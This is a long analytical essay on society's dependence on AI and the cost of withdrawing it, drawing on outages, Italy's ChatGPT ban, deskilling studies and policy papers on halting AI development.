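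### Three AI services fail on the same morning

On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages during the working morning on the US East Coast. Individual outages are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called it unusual for all three to fail at once. The times below come mainly from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

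| Service | Reported trouble (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 to 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | From 13:30, for about 3.5 hours in some services | An outage at a computing center in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 14:43 to 15:17, then a second period of errors | A routing error, for the first period |

All three had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes. If OpenAI's second round of errors came soon after the first, the overlap could have been about an hour and a half. Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) supports the longer figure, as it reports that OpenAI's problems lasted until 16:55. Either figure is much shorter than the three hours in the headline of Cornelißen's *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (2026).

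The outage was also only partial. Claude's Sonnet model kept working while the more powerful Opus returned errors, and many sessions already under way survived, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026). Some users reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google's status page showed none. A user quoted in Lyon's *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (2026) joked that a Gemini model was the only coding model left. Anyone running a model on their own hardware would have been unaffected. The outage fell some way short of a loss of the whole class, though it was the nearest the world has come to one.

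Nobody has confirmed a common cause. The Memphis outage is the best candidate for the Claude and Grok failures, which began within about seven minutes of each other. SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, apologized to "compute partners" affected by the outage, and Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceXAI's parent company, SpaceX. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for a SpaceX data center, which is also in Memphis. OpenAI's failure came more than an hour later and had its own explanation, although users arriving from the other two services may have added to the load.

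Geo News' *Major AI platforms reportedly suffer widespread outages* (2026) mentions user complaints about Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, but Cloudflare had not reported a major incident when journalists checked. People who can't load a page often guess wrongly whose fault it is.

Pure coincidence seems unlikely. If each service failed at random for three hours once a month, all three would be down together about once in 1,600 years. Real failures cluster in busy hours, which makes an overlap much more likely. A company that pays for two AI services as insurance should not assume they will fail independently.

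The recorded consequences were mild. Most of the work people give to chatbots can wait a few hours. Tiwari (2026), in *Global AI Blackout*, counted more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States and 2,800 in India, but these counts don't measure how much work people lost. Cornelißen thought programmers using AI agents were the worst off, because the obvious alternatives had all failed at the same time. Some Codex users also had to reconnect their mobile devices afterwards. Monitor reported that life had gone on, though Slovenes had to write their own code for an afternoon.

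### Italy blocks ChatGPT

Italy's ban on ChatGPT lasted longer and produced better data. In March 2023 the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting its training data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy on March 31 and restored it on April 28, after adding privacy notices and an age check.

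The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban as a natural experiment. They compared the hourly output of Italian programmers with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe before and after the ban, using data on more than 8,000 professionals from GitHub, a site where people store and share code. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. If the recovery was complete, each programmer lost about one day's work out of 18 working days that month.

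The 50% figure is hard to believe as a measure of dependence. ChatGPT was four months old, and many programmers did not use it. If 30% of all programmers had relied on it so heavily that they stopped work altogether, total output would have fallen by only 30%. Some of the drop must have had another cause, such as time spent looking for a way around the block, or noise in two days of data.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later repeated their analysis with daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and got different results. Without ChatGPT, less experienced Italian users briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones did less of their routine work. The second study deserves more weight because it is larger and also measures quality, and it found no sign of a general collapse.

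The economist Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI had stock returns about 9% lower during the ban than less exposed ones. Four weeks without a chatbot can't explain a gap that large. A company worth 15 times its annual profit is worth 180 months of profit, so losing a month's profit should reduce its value by only about 0.6%. Investors may have feared that Italy would restrict AI for years, or the exposed companies may have done badly for unrelated reasons.

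Many Italians still had access to ChatGPT or something close to it during the ban. The first study found a jump in searches for tools that hide a user's location and in the use of Tor, a network that does the same. An Italian programmer also put up a substitute called PizzaGPT, which passed questions to OpenAI's models through a connection the company had not blocked. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, stayed available throughout. The ban is therefore evidence about losing one convenient product, and the recovery was quick partly because people could easily get that product back.

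### Two reversals

Anthropic withdrew two models for a few weeks in June 2026 because of a US government order about foreign nationals. Most customers lost only the difference between the best model and the next best. That difference may be close to nothing for routine work, but it would matter more to someone whose task only the best model could do.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT without warning. GPT-5 was more capable by most measures, but some users had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmer manner and protested loudly. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It removed the model again in February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice, when only about 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day.

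### From hours to months

Losses from a short outage can understate the cost of a long one, because people postpone their work and catch up later. Suppose AI provides a function worth $100 million a day. A three-hour outage interrupts $12.5 million of work, but if users make up 80% of it the next day, they lose only $2.5 million. At that rate, a month without AI would cost $600 million. But users couldn't make up a month's work in a day, and if they had no other way to do it, the month would cost $3 billion.

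Projecting from the first days of a longer ban can overstate the total loss, as the Italian programmers' quick recovery suggests. If users in the same example find a fallback after two days that covers 60% of the function, the loss for the month is about $1.3 billion. A projection from the three-hour outage would be less than half of that, and one from the first two days would be more than double.

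It would therefore be most useful to know how good the fallback becomes after the first few days, but there is little evidence on this. Italians recovered partly by reaching the same models through other routes. The Pentagon's seven months don't show how well an organization copes without AI either, because it kept using Claude until the replacement was ready. They do show how long an organization with strict security rules needs to change suppliers, and that it can do so during a war.

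In a class withdrawal, the fallback would be people and older software, and its quality would depend on whether those people had kept their skills. On September 3, users could reasonably expect service to return by the afternoon, so it made sense to wait, but a company that expected AI to be gone for years would start hiring and redesigning its work. Those changes might reduce the daily loss over time, but none of these episodes lasted long enough or removed enough AI to show by how much.

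A company could run a deliberate trial by asking one department to work without AI for a month and measuring what happened, much as the ARPANET's operators held rehearsals. New York City may provide some evidence of this kind. Geo News reported that in early September 2026 the city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, imposed a one-year ban on AI for most of its students. The ban covers a whole class of technology for longer than any of the episodes above, although schools can't easily stop students from using AI at home.

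## Can people take the work back after relying on AI?

If AI went away, people would have to take back much of its work. The disruption would depend on how well they did that work on the first day and how long they took to regain their old standard.

People may do badly without AI because they have lost a skill, never learned it, or got out of the habit of concentrating. Few studies separate these causes, even though an expert who has got out of the habit of concentrating might recover within days, while a beginner could need years of training.

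### Did AI make doctors worse at finding polyps?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using AI to spot polyps in late 2021. The clinics switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors kept doing many examinations unaided. All 19 doctors were veterans, averaging nearly 28 years of experience.

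The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The confidence interval for this six-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

Disuse is a poor explanation for the drop, because the number of unaided examinations in the study fell by only 18%. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. But working conditions also changed, because Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening program in January 2022 and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas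 in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it the previous fall. That could easily happen if the new patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were more rushed. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this omission important.

Critics also point out that other measures did not fall significantly, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls difficult to square with genuine skill loss. This objection is only partly right, because the average number of adenomas per examination dropped by about 20%, almost the same proportion as the main measure. That average varies so much between patients that the drop could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which matter most, did not change.

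A newer trial in Norway found no loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across, so their figures are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

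| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian trial is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error allows a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. They also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors benefited from AI, but they were gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

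The two studies could both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after people stop using AI. If so, unaided work would be worst in the first days after AI is withdrawn and would then improve without formal retraining.

### Students who learned less

Trials with students have found clearer effects, but mostly on learning. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practiced, and then they took an exam without help. The researchers randomly chose which classes could use AI during practice.

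Some classes got an ordinary chat tool based on GPT-4. Others got a tutor version that had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

| AI during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat tool | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

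The ordinary tool gave the right answer only about half the time, but the researchers think its mistakes did less harm than students' habit of asking it for solutions. Students who used it did not think they had learned less. Each exam covered that day's topic, so the 17% gap mainly reflects a failure to learn and provides little evidence of how quickly people lose skills they already have.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in adults after 10 to 15 minutes of using AI. In the better controlled of their two experiments with fractions, people who had just lost access to GPT-5 solved 71% of the test problems, compared with 77% for people who never had it. Those who had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the AI,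 so the gap between these two groups may partly reflect differences that existed beforehand.

People don't forget fractions in 15 minutes, so the drop more likely came from missed practice and less effort. Liu and colleagues did not test whether it lasted. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) also leaves it unclear whether people lost skill. People who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 11% fewer puzzles per minute on their own than people who had not, but weaker players may have been more likely to ask. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a randomized programming experiment by Shen and Tamkin found that people with AI learned less about an unfamiliar code library.

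### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have relied on automation for decades, so they offer better evidence about the long run. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off various automatic systems. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each.

The pilots' ability to read the instruments and fly by hand was mostly intact, though few of them practiced flying without any automatic help. They did worse at the mental tasks that automation normally handles. Without the flight computer, seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the navigation exercise without a significant error. When the researchers secretly made an altimeter faulty, every pilot noticed something was wrong, but 12 still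 strayed from their assigned altitude.

None of the pilots practiced the older navigation method in regular flying. But the study has no record of how well they had once used it, so it can't show how much skill they lost or how fast. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, which again makes it hard to separate forgetting from inattention.

Judgment seems to fade sooner than physical skill. This is worrying for AI because much of the work people now give it involves keeping track of a situation, diagnosing a fault or deciding what to do next. A company could watch its staff handle routine tasks without AI and wrongly conclude that they could also deal with an emergency.

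### A model with a tipping point

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to calculate the point at which relying on AI makes human skill collapse. Their model follows human skill, *H*, and the share of tasks people delegate to AI, *D*. Both run from 0 to 1. The first equation gives the change in skill over time:

**dH/dt = α (H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − β H D**

The first part is learning, which comes only from the tasks people still do themselves and is fastest when they have some skill but have not mastered the work. The learning rate is α, and a small constant, ε = 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning. The second part is forgetting, which has rate β and increases as people delegate more.

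The second equation gives the change in delegation:

**dD/dt = γ (K − H)(1 − D) D + δ D (1 − D) D̄**

Here *K* is the AI's ability relative to a human expert's. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when the average delegation in the population, D̄, is higher. The constants γ and δ set the strength of these two influences. Delegation can reinforce itself, because it reduces people's skill, which increases the AI's advantage over them and encourages more delegation.

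Park and colleagues used published studies, including the Polish one, to estimate a forgetting rate of 2% a week. At that rate, e^(−0.02 × 12), or about 79%, of the original skill remains after 12 weeks, which matches the fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. They acknowledge that this match doesn't test the model, because they fitted one number to one observation. The calculation also treats the 12 weeks as continuous use of AI, although the doctors did almost half their examinations without it.

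The tipping point comes from a simulation of 100 people over 200 time steps. When the AI's ability is below 0.80, average human skill stays above 0.80. Skill drops to 0.59 when the AI reaches 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to 0.05 at 0.95. Park and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.85, where skill falls most steeply. When they changed the settings, the threshold ranged from roughly 0.82 to 0.92.

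The threshold of 0.85 comes from the simulation, not from the equations alone. In the equations, a fully skilled population that delegates nothing remains stable until AI capability reaches 1, the level of human experts. The simulation tips earlier because random variation pushes some people into heavy delegation, and others follow. The result depends on how much randomness the simulation includes and where people start (a skill of about 0.8, with 10% of tasks delegated). It also depends on a setting, absent from both equations, for how broad the AI's abilities are.

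GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 on the paper's measure, which compares AI and human scores on four professional benchmarks. Taken literally, this means the world passed the tipping point more than three years ago, but Park and colleagues treat these scores as upper bounds, and a model that does well on a bar exam can't necessarily do a lawyer's job. The simulation's time steps also have no fixed length, so it doesn't predict when a collapse would show up.

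They concede that the evidence supports the model's decay rates but not its threshold, which they call a hypothesis. The evidence for the decay rates is also weak. For students, they spread the 17% exam gap over four sessions as if skill had faded steadily, although each session had its own topic and exam. For pilots, they use a 38% failure rate and assume that nearly all the pilots could once have passed. They attribute the 38% to another paper by Casner and Schooler, but it matches the failure rate on one of the eight navigation tasks in the simulator study. Failure rates on the other tasks ranged from zero to 44%, so choosing a different task could have produced a forgetting rate near zero.

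### Would recovery take centuries?

Park and colleagues also claim that the loss is practically irreversible, and that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. This claim does not follow from their equation, but it matters more for withdrawal than the tipping point does because, if true, it would make the replacement time extremely long.

In a withdrawal, nobody can delegate to AI, so *D* is zero and the forgetting term disappears. Skill then rises from any starting point. Solving the first equation for the time it takes to go from no skill to half gives:

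**time = [ln(0.51 / 0.50) − ln(0.01 / 1)] / (1.01 α) ≈ 4.6 / α**

With the paper's learning rate of 0.05, this is about 92 time steps. The paper's supplement gives about 2,000, or 100 / α, which is more than 20 times too long. The error seems to come from assuming that learning stays as slow as it is at the start, but in the equation it speeds up as skill returns. Elsewhere, the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 steps with the same constant, which is much closer to 92.

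The equation also predicts that recovery from the decade of delegation would take years rather than centuries. Suppose 100 time steps make up ten years. If people start fully skilled and delegate everything, their skill falls to 5% by the end of the decade at the simulation's forgetting rate of 0.03. Without AI, they would be back to half their full skill in about five and a half years and to 90% in about ten. That would still be a very long interruption for a hospital or a power grid.

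With a much lower learning rate, recovery would again take centuries. Park and colleagues estimate a rate of 0.013 from school mathematics scores in 15 countries. If that rate is per year, going from no skill to half would take about 350 years. But children start with no mathematics and learn a good deal in ten years of school, so this rate can't describe how fast people learn when someone teaches them.

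A voluntary return would be hard in practice, as it is in the model, because each person has a reason to keep using AI as long as it is available and better than an unpracticed person, so skill stays low. A government ban would remove that obstacle, but the government would still have to get through the years of poor performance.

### When the experts retire

The two equations treat skill as a single average and assume nobody leaves or joins. A real profession can lose its skills even if no individual forgets anything, because experts retire and their replacements learned the job with AI. Park and colleagues added turnover to one simulation by replacing 2% of people at each step with newcomers who had the average skill of everyone else. This is crude because newcomers to most professions start with little skill and take years to train.

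*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls lost skill the simplest problem to fix in principle, because people should regain it by resuming the old practice. Someone who never had the skill needs a teacher, a training program and supervised work. If a hospital has closed the program and its teachers have retired, as many COBOL programmers have, it has to rebuild the training first.

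How long it takes to take work back from AI can depend on how many experts are left. Suppose a country needs 100 specialists, and each can fully train one newcomer every five years. If 50 remain, the country can have 100 again in five years. If only five remain, their number doubles to 10, 20, 40, 80, then 160, so it takes 25 years to pass 100, even if nobody retires. Written procedures, recordings and foreign teachers could shorten this considerably.

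People who learn with AI do not always end up less skilled. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors whose first colonoscopy training included AI later scored better on quality measures than those with conventional training. The study covered only six doctors, but its results and those for the tutor version of GPT-4 suggest that the design of the training matters. A tool that points out what a trainee missed could teach more than one that does the whole job.

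### Keeping the fallback in practice

Some industries already require people to practice work they may suddenly have to do. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes the American rules. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active license. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming, and every operator takes an annual operating test. Airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

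These rules cover short gaps in practice, so the 40 hours are no guide to how long people would need after years of relying on AI. The pilots' rule also doesn't address much of the problem, because takeoffs and landings exercise hand skills more than navigation skills, and Casner and colleagues found that the hand skills were mostly intact while the navigation skills had faded.

Park and colleagues simulated how much skill people keep if they must do some tasks without AI. With AI at 0.90, average skill is 0.16 with no practice rule, 0.31 if people do 20% of tasks unaided, and 0.53 if they do 40%. The 20% rule preserves 92% more skill than no rule, as they report, but still leaves people with less than a third of full skill. The Polish doctors did about 47% of their later examinations without AI, more than any of the simulated rules would require, and their detection rate apparently fell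 anyway. If the cause was inattention, more unaided work may not have been the right remedy.

An organization can't rely on retraining people after AI fails as its fallback, because training takes time and skills keep fading in the meantime. Suppose it needs 100 capable reviewers at all times and loses 10% of its review capacity each month. If new training has no effect until the fourth month after a failure, the organization must have about 137 capable reviewers when the AI fails, because three months of losses would leave it with about 100 (137 × 0.9³).

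Gan and Gan also argue that better AI can weaken the fallback, because organizations have less reason to pay for human skill while the AI is catching nearly every error. In their invented example, an organization with an excellent automatic checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails. An organization with a weaker checker keeps its staff in practice, and catches 86.8% while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. The incentive is plausible, and it means that an organization's record with AI is a poor guide to how it would cope without it.

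Practice can still be worth its cost. In the worked example of a function worth $100 million a day with a 90-day replacement time, raising the fallback's coverage from 60% to 80% saves $1.8 billion if withdrawal happens. If the necessary practice costs $20 million a year, the expected savings exceed the cost when the annual chance of withdrawal is above about 1.1%.

Somebody also has to check that the practice happens and works. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots kept up their manual skills and could not easily find out how often they flew manually.

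## Do the historical thresholds transfer to AI?

In the historical cases, societies gave up a technology when they had a good fallback, a quick replacement, or enough time and money to build one. Some researchers expect AI to leave societies with none of these.

### The entanglement argument

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how this could happen without anyone choosing it. A company that lets AI make decisions works faster than one that waits for people, so its competitors have to do the same or lose business. People then can't follow the work closely enough to check it, and keeping up takes more AI. Employees lose the skills they would need to take over again. Eventually, switching AI off would risk the collapse of markets and essential infrastructure. Armed forces are under even more pressure, because a country that removed AI from its military could lose to one that kept it.

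The early steps in the argument are plausible, since each is a sensible response to competition. The last step, from heavy dependence to collapse, needs more evidence. German industry leaders predicted a similar collapse if the country lost Russian gas, and they were wrong.

*Position*, a paper by Kim, Lee and colleagues for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that "AI lock-in" is already emerging among individuals, societies and nations. It defines this as excessive reliance that weakens human skills and leaves people exposed when AI is unavailable or compromised, which is broader than what economists mean by lock-in. A student who can't write an essay without a chatbot fits the definition, even though the school could still ban chatbots tomorrow. The paper develops its argument through scenarios, which can show how dependence might escalate but not how far it has gone.

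*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett rates growing societal dependence as "difficult" to reverse and five others, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, as "almost impossible." He also expects dependence and the political influence of AI companies to make each other worse. These ratings are one researcher's judgment, but they suggest that dependence is not the hardest of these problems to reverse.

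### Why AI might be easier to give up

Rival AI models are close substitutes for one another, as the Pentagon found when it replaced Claude, but withdrawing the whole class would remove them all. If a government banned only the most capable models, known as frontier models, older or smaller ones would still be good substitutes for many tasks, as Norwegian gas was for Russian gas.

Stopping the development of new models would be easier still. Under the plan Barnett considers, governments would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power, but people could keep using existing models. Society would forgo future improvements but keep every existing function, so the loss by this yardstick would be near zero. This is the best reply to the claim that dependence rules out restraint, but it works only if the existing models are safe enough to keep. If they are not, governments have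 to control every place that could run them. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, while running it takes only a few.

AI use is also recent. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so most of today's workers have done their jobs without it. This advantage shrinks as they retire. If 3% of workers retire each year and their replacements learn only with AI, about 11% of the workforce will lack experience of the old methods after four years, 26% after ten and 46% after twenty. Workers who have that experience may also have lost some of their skill.

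Many of the old methods survive, including spreadsheets, search engines and ordinary databases. They will remain a fallback only as long as somebody pays for them, and the Pentagon has already shut down several older systems that its AI platform replaced.

AI can help with its own removal. Models that translate COBOL could also turn an AI-run process into conventional software, or write instructions for the people taking it over. An insurer might have a model list the rules it applies to simple claims, test those rules against past decisions, and then run them without the model. This would work less well for tasks that are hard to reduce to rules, such as interpreting a long medical letter. It also requires advance notice, because an emergency shutdown would remove the model needed for the conversion. If the emergency were that the model could not be trusted, nobody should rely on replacement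 code it wrote.

### Why AI might be harder to give up

Most of the historical withdrawals affected one main function, such as electricity or refrigeration, but AI does many kinds of work in many sectors. If one sector needed 50,000 more workers to replace AI, employers could probably hire them from elsewhere. If 20 sectors each needed 50,000 at once, they would need a million in total and would be competing with each other to hire them. Governments could reduce this competition by withdrawing AI from one sector at a time, or by exempting a few essential uses, as they did for asthma inhalers that used CFCs. But AI exemptions would be harder to police, because a model exempted for diagnosing patients could also be used to write malicious software.

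Different AI products also share suppliers. Nine out of ten companies in the summer 2025 group at the startup incubator Y Combinator had built their products around AI from the start, and nearly all of them depended on models from three companies, according to Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. Customers who buy from several of these startups may think they have several fallbacks when they have one or two. The big suppliers can also fail together, as they did in the outages of September 3.

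Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, argues that a technology becomes infrastructure when people organize their work around it, need access to it to take part, and can't easily replace it. He wants regulators to assess AI for substitutability and lock-in as well as for accuracy and safety. His framework is conceptual, but it identifies what a regulator would need to find out before withdrawing an AI system.

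The same concentration makes a withdrawal easier to enforce. A handful of factories make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and Barnett points out that most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers. Inspectors could find these sites much more easily than they could find every computer that uses IPv4.

AI also spreads more easily than earlier dangerous technologies, as Shu and Wei (2026) emphasize in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*. A nuclear power station takes years to build, whereas a company can connect a new model to its existing software almost immediately. They predict that work will move to whichever system is most efficient and that other systems will then adapt to it, which is a version of Arthur's increasing returns. Institutions may not have time to plan an exit before they need one.

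Their prediction requires one system to keep its advantage for long enough. AI seems more likely to keep an advantage over human workers than one AI company is to keep an advantage over its rivals. Low friction can also make AI faster to remove, but that is less helpful to a company that has dismissed the people who used to do the work.

### Rivals who keep the technology

A country that gives up AI alone may fall behind competitors that don't. None of the successful withdrawals had quite this problem. Sweden lost nothing when its neighbors continued driving on the right. The CFC treaty covered nearly every country, and keeping CFCs would not have given any of them a decisive military advantage.

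Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt could work, because militaries want the same capabilities that make AI dangerous, and each country would suspect the others of continuing in secret. Barnett replies that countries could verify a halt by monitoring chips and large data centers. But this might not work for long. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, training an equally capable one would take about 400 chips after five years at the slowest rate, or fewer than 30 after two years at the fastest. Inspectors can find a data center with 100,000 chips, but 30 chips would be easy to hide. Barnett therefore thinks a lasting halt would also need restrictions on research.

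Criminals who keep AI are another kind of rival. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that operators of power and water systems can take years to install security fixes, which gives attackers plenty of time. If those operators gave up AI while attackers kept it, they would find and repair weaknesses more slowly than before. A government could let security teams keep their models, but then it would no longer be giving up the whole class.

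### Who repairs what AI built?

Software written by AI doesn't need AI to keep running, just as COBOL programs run long after the programmers who wrote them have retired. Problems arise when something breaks or has to change. Suppose an AI-built system needs 100 changes a month and the remaining programmers can make only 60 without AI. After a year, they are 480 changes behind. If 70 of the 100 changes were new features that could wait, a freeze on new features could make the workload manageable for a time, since the same programmers could easily handle the 30 essential repairs.

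That calculation assumes programmers understand the system. If AI wrote it quickly and nobody read the code, the programmers would first have to work out what it does, as the IRS has had to do with its old tax programs. IRS staff had at least worked on that code for decades. A company could reduce the problem by having people approve designs and maintain independent tests, but this slows development, which competition discourages.

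### Where AI stands on the yardstick

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees use it at work at least a few times a year and 16% use it daily. These figures measure adoption, so estimating dependence from them, even roughly, requires assuming what each user would lose without it.

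The United States has roughly 160 million employees, so about 26 million use AI every day. If each needed an extra hour a day to do the same work without it, and an hour's work is worth $50, the loss would be about $1.3 billion per working day, slightly more than the estimate for a GPS outage. Over 250 working days it comes to about $320 billion, or 1% of an economy of roughly $32 trillion. With 15 extra minutes a day, the loss would be 0.25% of GDP, and with three extra hours it would be 3%. These losses are within or below the range that Bachmann and colleagues predicted for Germany without Russian gas.

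This estimate assumes that people can do the work by hand, so, like Japan's fuel bill, it measures the loss after they have turned to a fallback. It excludes less frequent users, systems that run without an employee, and knock-on effects. For example, if a hospital's scheduling software stopped working, the hospital could lose far more than the time of the clerk who uses it.

The economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it. These figures measure the effect of spending on AI, not how much the country depends on using it. If construction stopped, the country would lose much of the 0.3% even if every existing model kept working.

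| Input | Evidence in late 2026 | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence level | 16% of US employees use AI daily | The value of that work, and of systems that run unattended |
| Fallback | Rival models, if only one supplier goes | How much people and older software could cover after the first week |
| Replacement time | About seven months for the Pentagon to change suppliers | How long it would take to rebuild without frontier models |
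| Tolerable interruption | British banks and insurers have set limits for important services | Limits for most other work that now uses AI |

Based on the available figures, the United States could probably still give up frontier AI at a bearable cost to the economy as a whole. Some hospitals, software companies or military units may already depend on it much more than the overall economy does.

### One supplier, or every frontier model?

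Two withdrawals from the same sector can differ greatly in cost. In a hypothetical country, insurers use frontier models to assess claims, work worth $50 million a day. Company A's model handles 40% of it.

| | Replace Company A | Withdraw all frontier models | Withdraw them after preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence level (per day) | $20 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Fallback covers | 90% | 40% | 80% |
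| Replacement time | 60 days | 2 years | 1 year |
| Cost of withdrawal | $120 million | $21.9 billion | $3.65 billion |
| Wait for a claim filed on day 30 | About 3 days | 45 days | 7.5 days |

Withdrawing every model costs more than 180 times as much as replacing Company A, although the dependence level is only 2.5 times as high. The rest of the difference comes from the weaker fallback and the time needed to hire and train people.

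The waiting times come from the backlog. If insurers can handle only 40% of new claims, then after 30 days they have 18 days' worth of claims waiting. At 40% of the normal speed, clearing those takes 45 days. If customers can wait at most 30 days for a decision, the insurers pass that limit after 20 days. If they could handle 80% of new claims, they would pass it after 120 days. That would give them much more time to hire, but they would still need to handle a larger share of claims before then.

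Replacing Company A could also go wrong. The other suppliers' workload in this sector would rise by about 60% overnight. Absorbing that work would be easy if only insurers were switching, but much harder if all of Company A's customers switched at once. Company A's data centers could run its rivals' models if somebody arranged it, unless the data centers were the reason for the withdrawal.

### When an AI company fails, does its service stop?

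People who call an AI company too big to fail are often talking about investors rather than users. Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* (2025) describes OpenAI as so central to the AI economy that its trouble could put other companies and investors at significant risk, with more than $1 trillion in spending promises at stake. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, thinks this story helps the industry politically, because a president who fears a stock market crash is less likely to withdraw support. The Fulcrum's *Is AI Too Big to Fail?* says the public would probably have to rescue failing AI companies, but argues that better rules could prevent this. Zitron, in *Premium*, objects that people use the phrase "too big to fail" without comparing AI to past cases or doing research.

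A large AI company's bankruptcy might well cause a recession without ending its service. Suppose a company earns $30 billion a year from customers, spends $24 billion running its models, and spends another $40 billion on research and new data centers. It loses $34 billion a year and goes bankrupt if investors stop funding it. But the existing service earns $6 billion more than it costs to run, so a buyer would have good reason to keep it going. If running the models cost $36 billion instead, a buyer would have to raise prices by 20% to break even, assuming every customer stayed.

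This makes an AI company easier to wind down than a bank, whose customers can destroy it by withdrawing their money. The main danger is that the service stops before a buyer takes over. An unpaid data center owner could switch off the servers, and the engineers who understand the system might leave. A government could lend enough to run the service for a few months and still let the shareholders lose everything. The rules for global banks already separate a company from its critical functions in this way, though the score used to rank those banks would need changes before it could measure dependence on AI.

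A rescue could also make later withdrawal harder. A government that had lent billions to an AI company, or owned part of it, would lose money by ordering its models off the market. Rescuing the company along with its service would therefore lower the government's rollback threshold, even if users could easily do without that company.

### What exit plans measure

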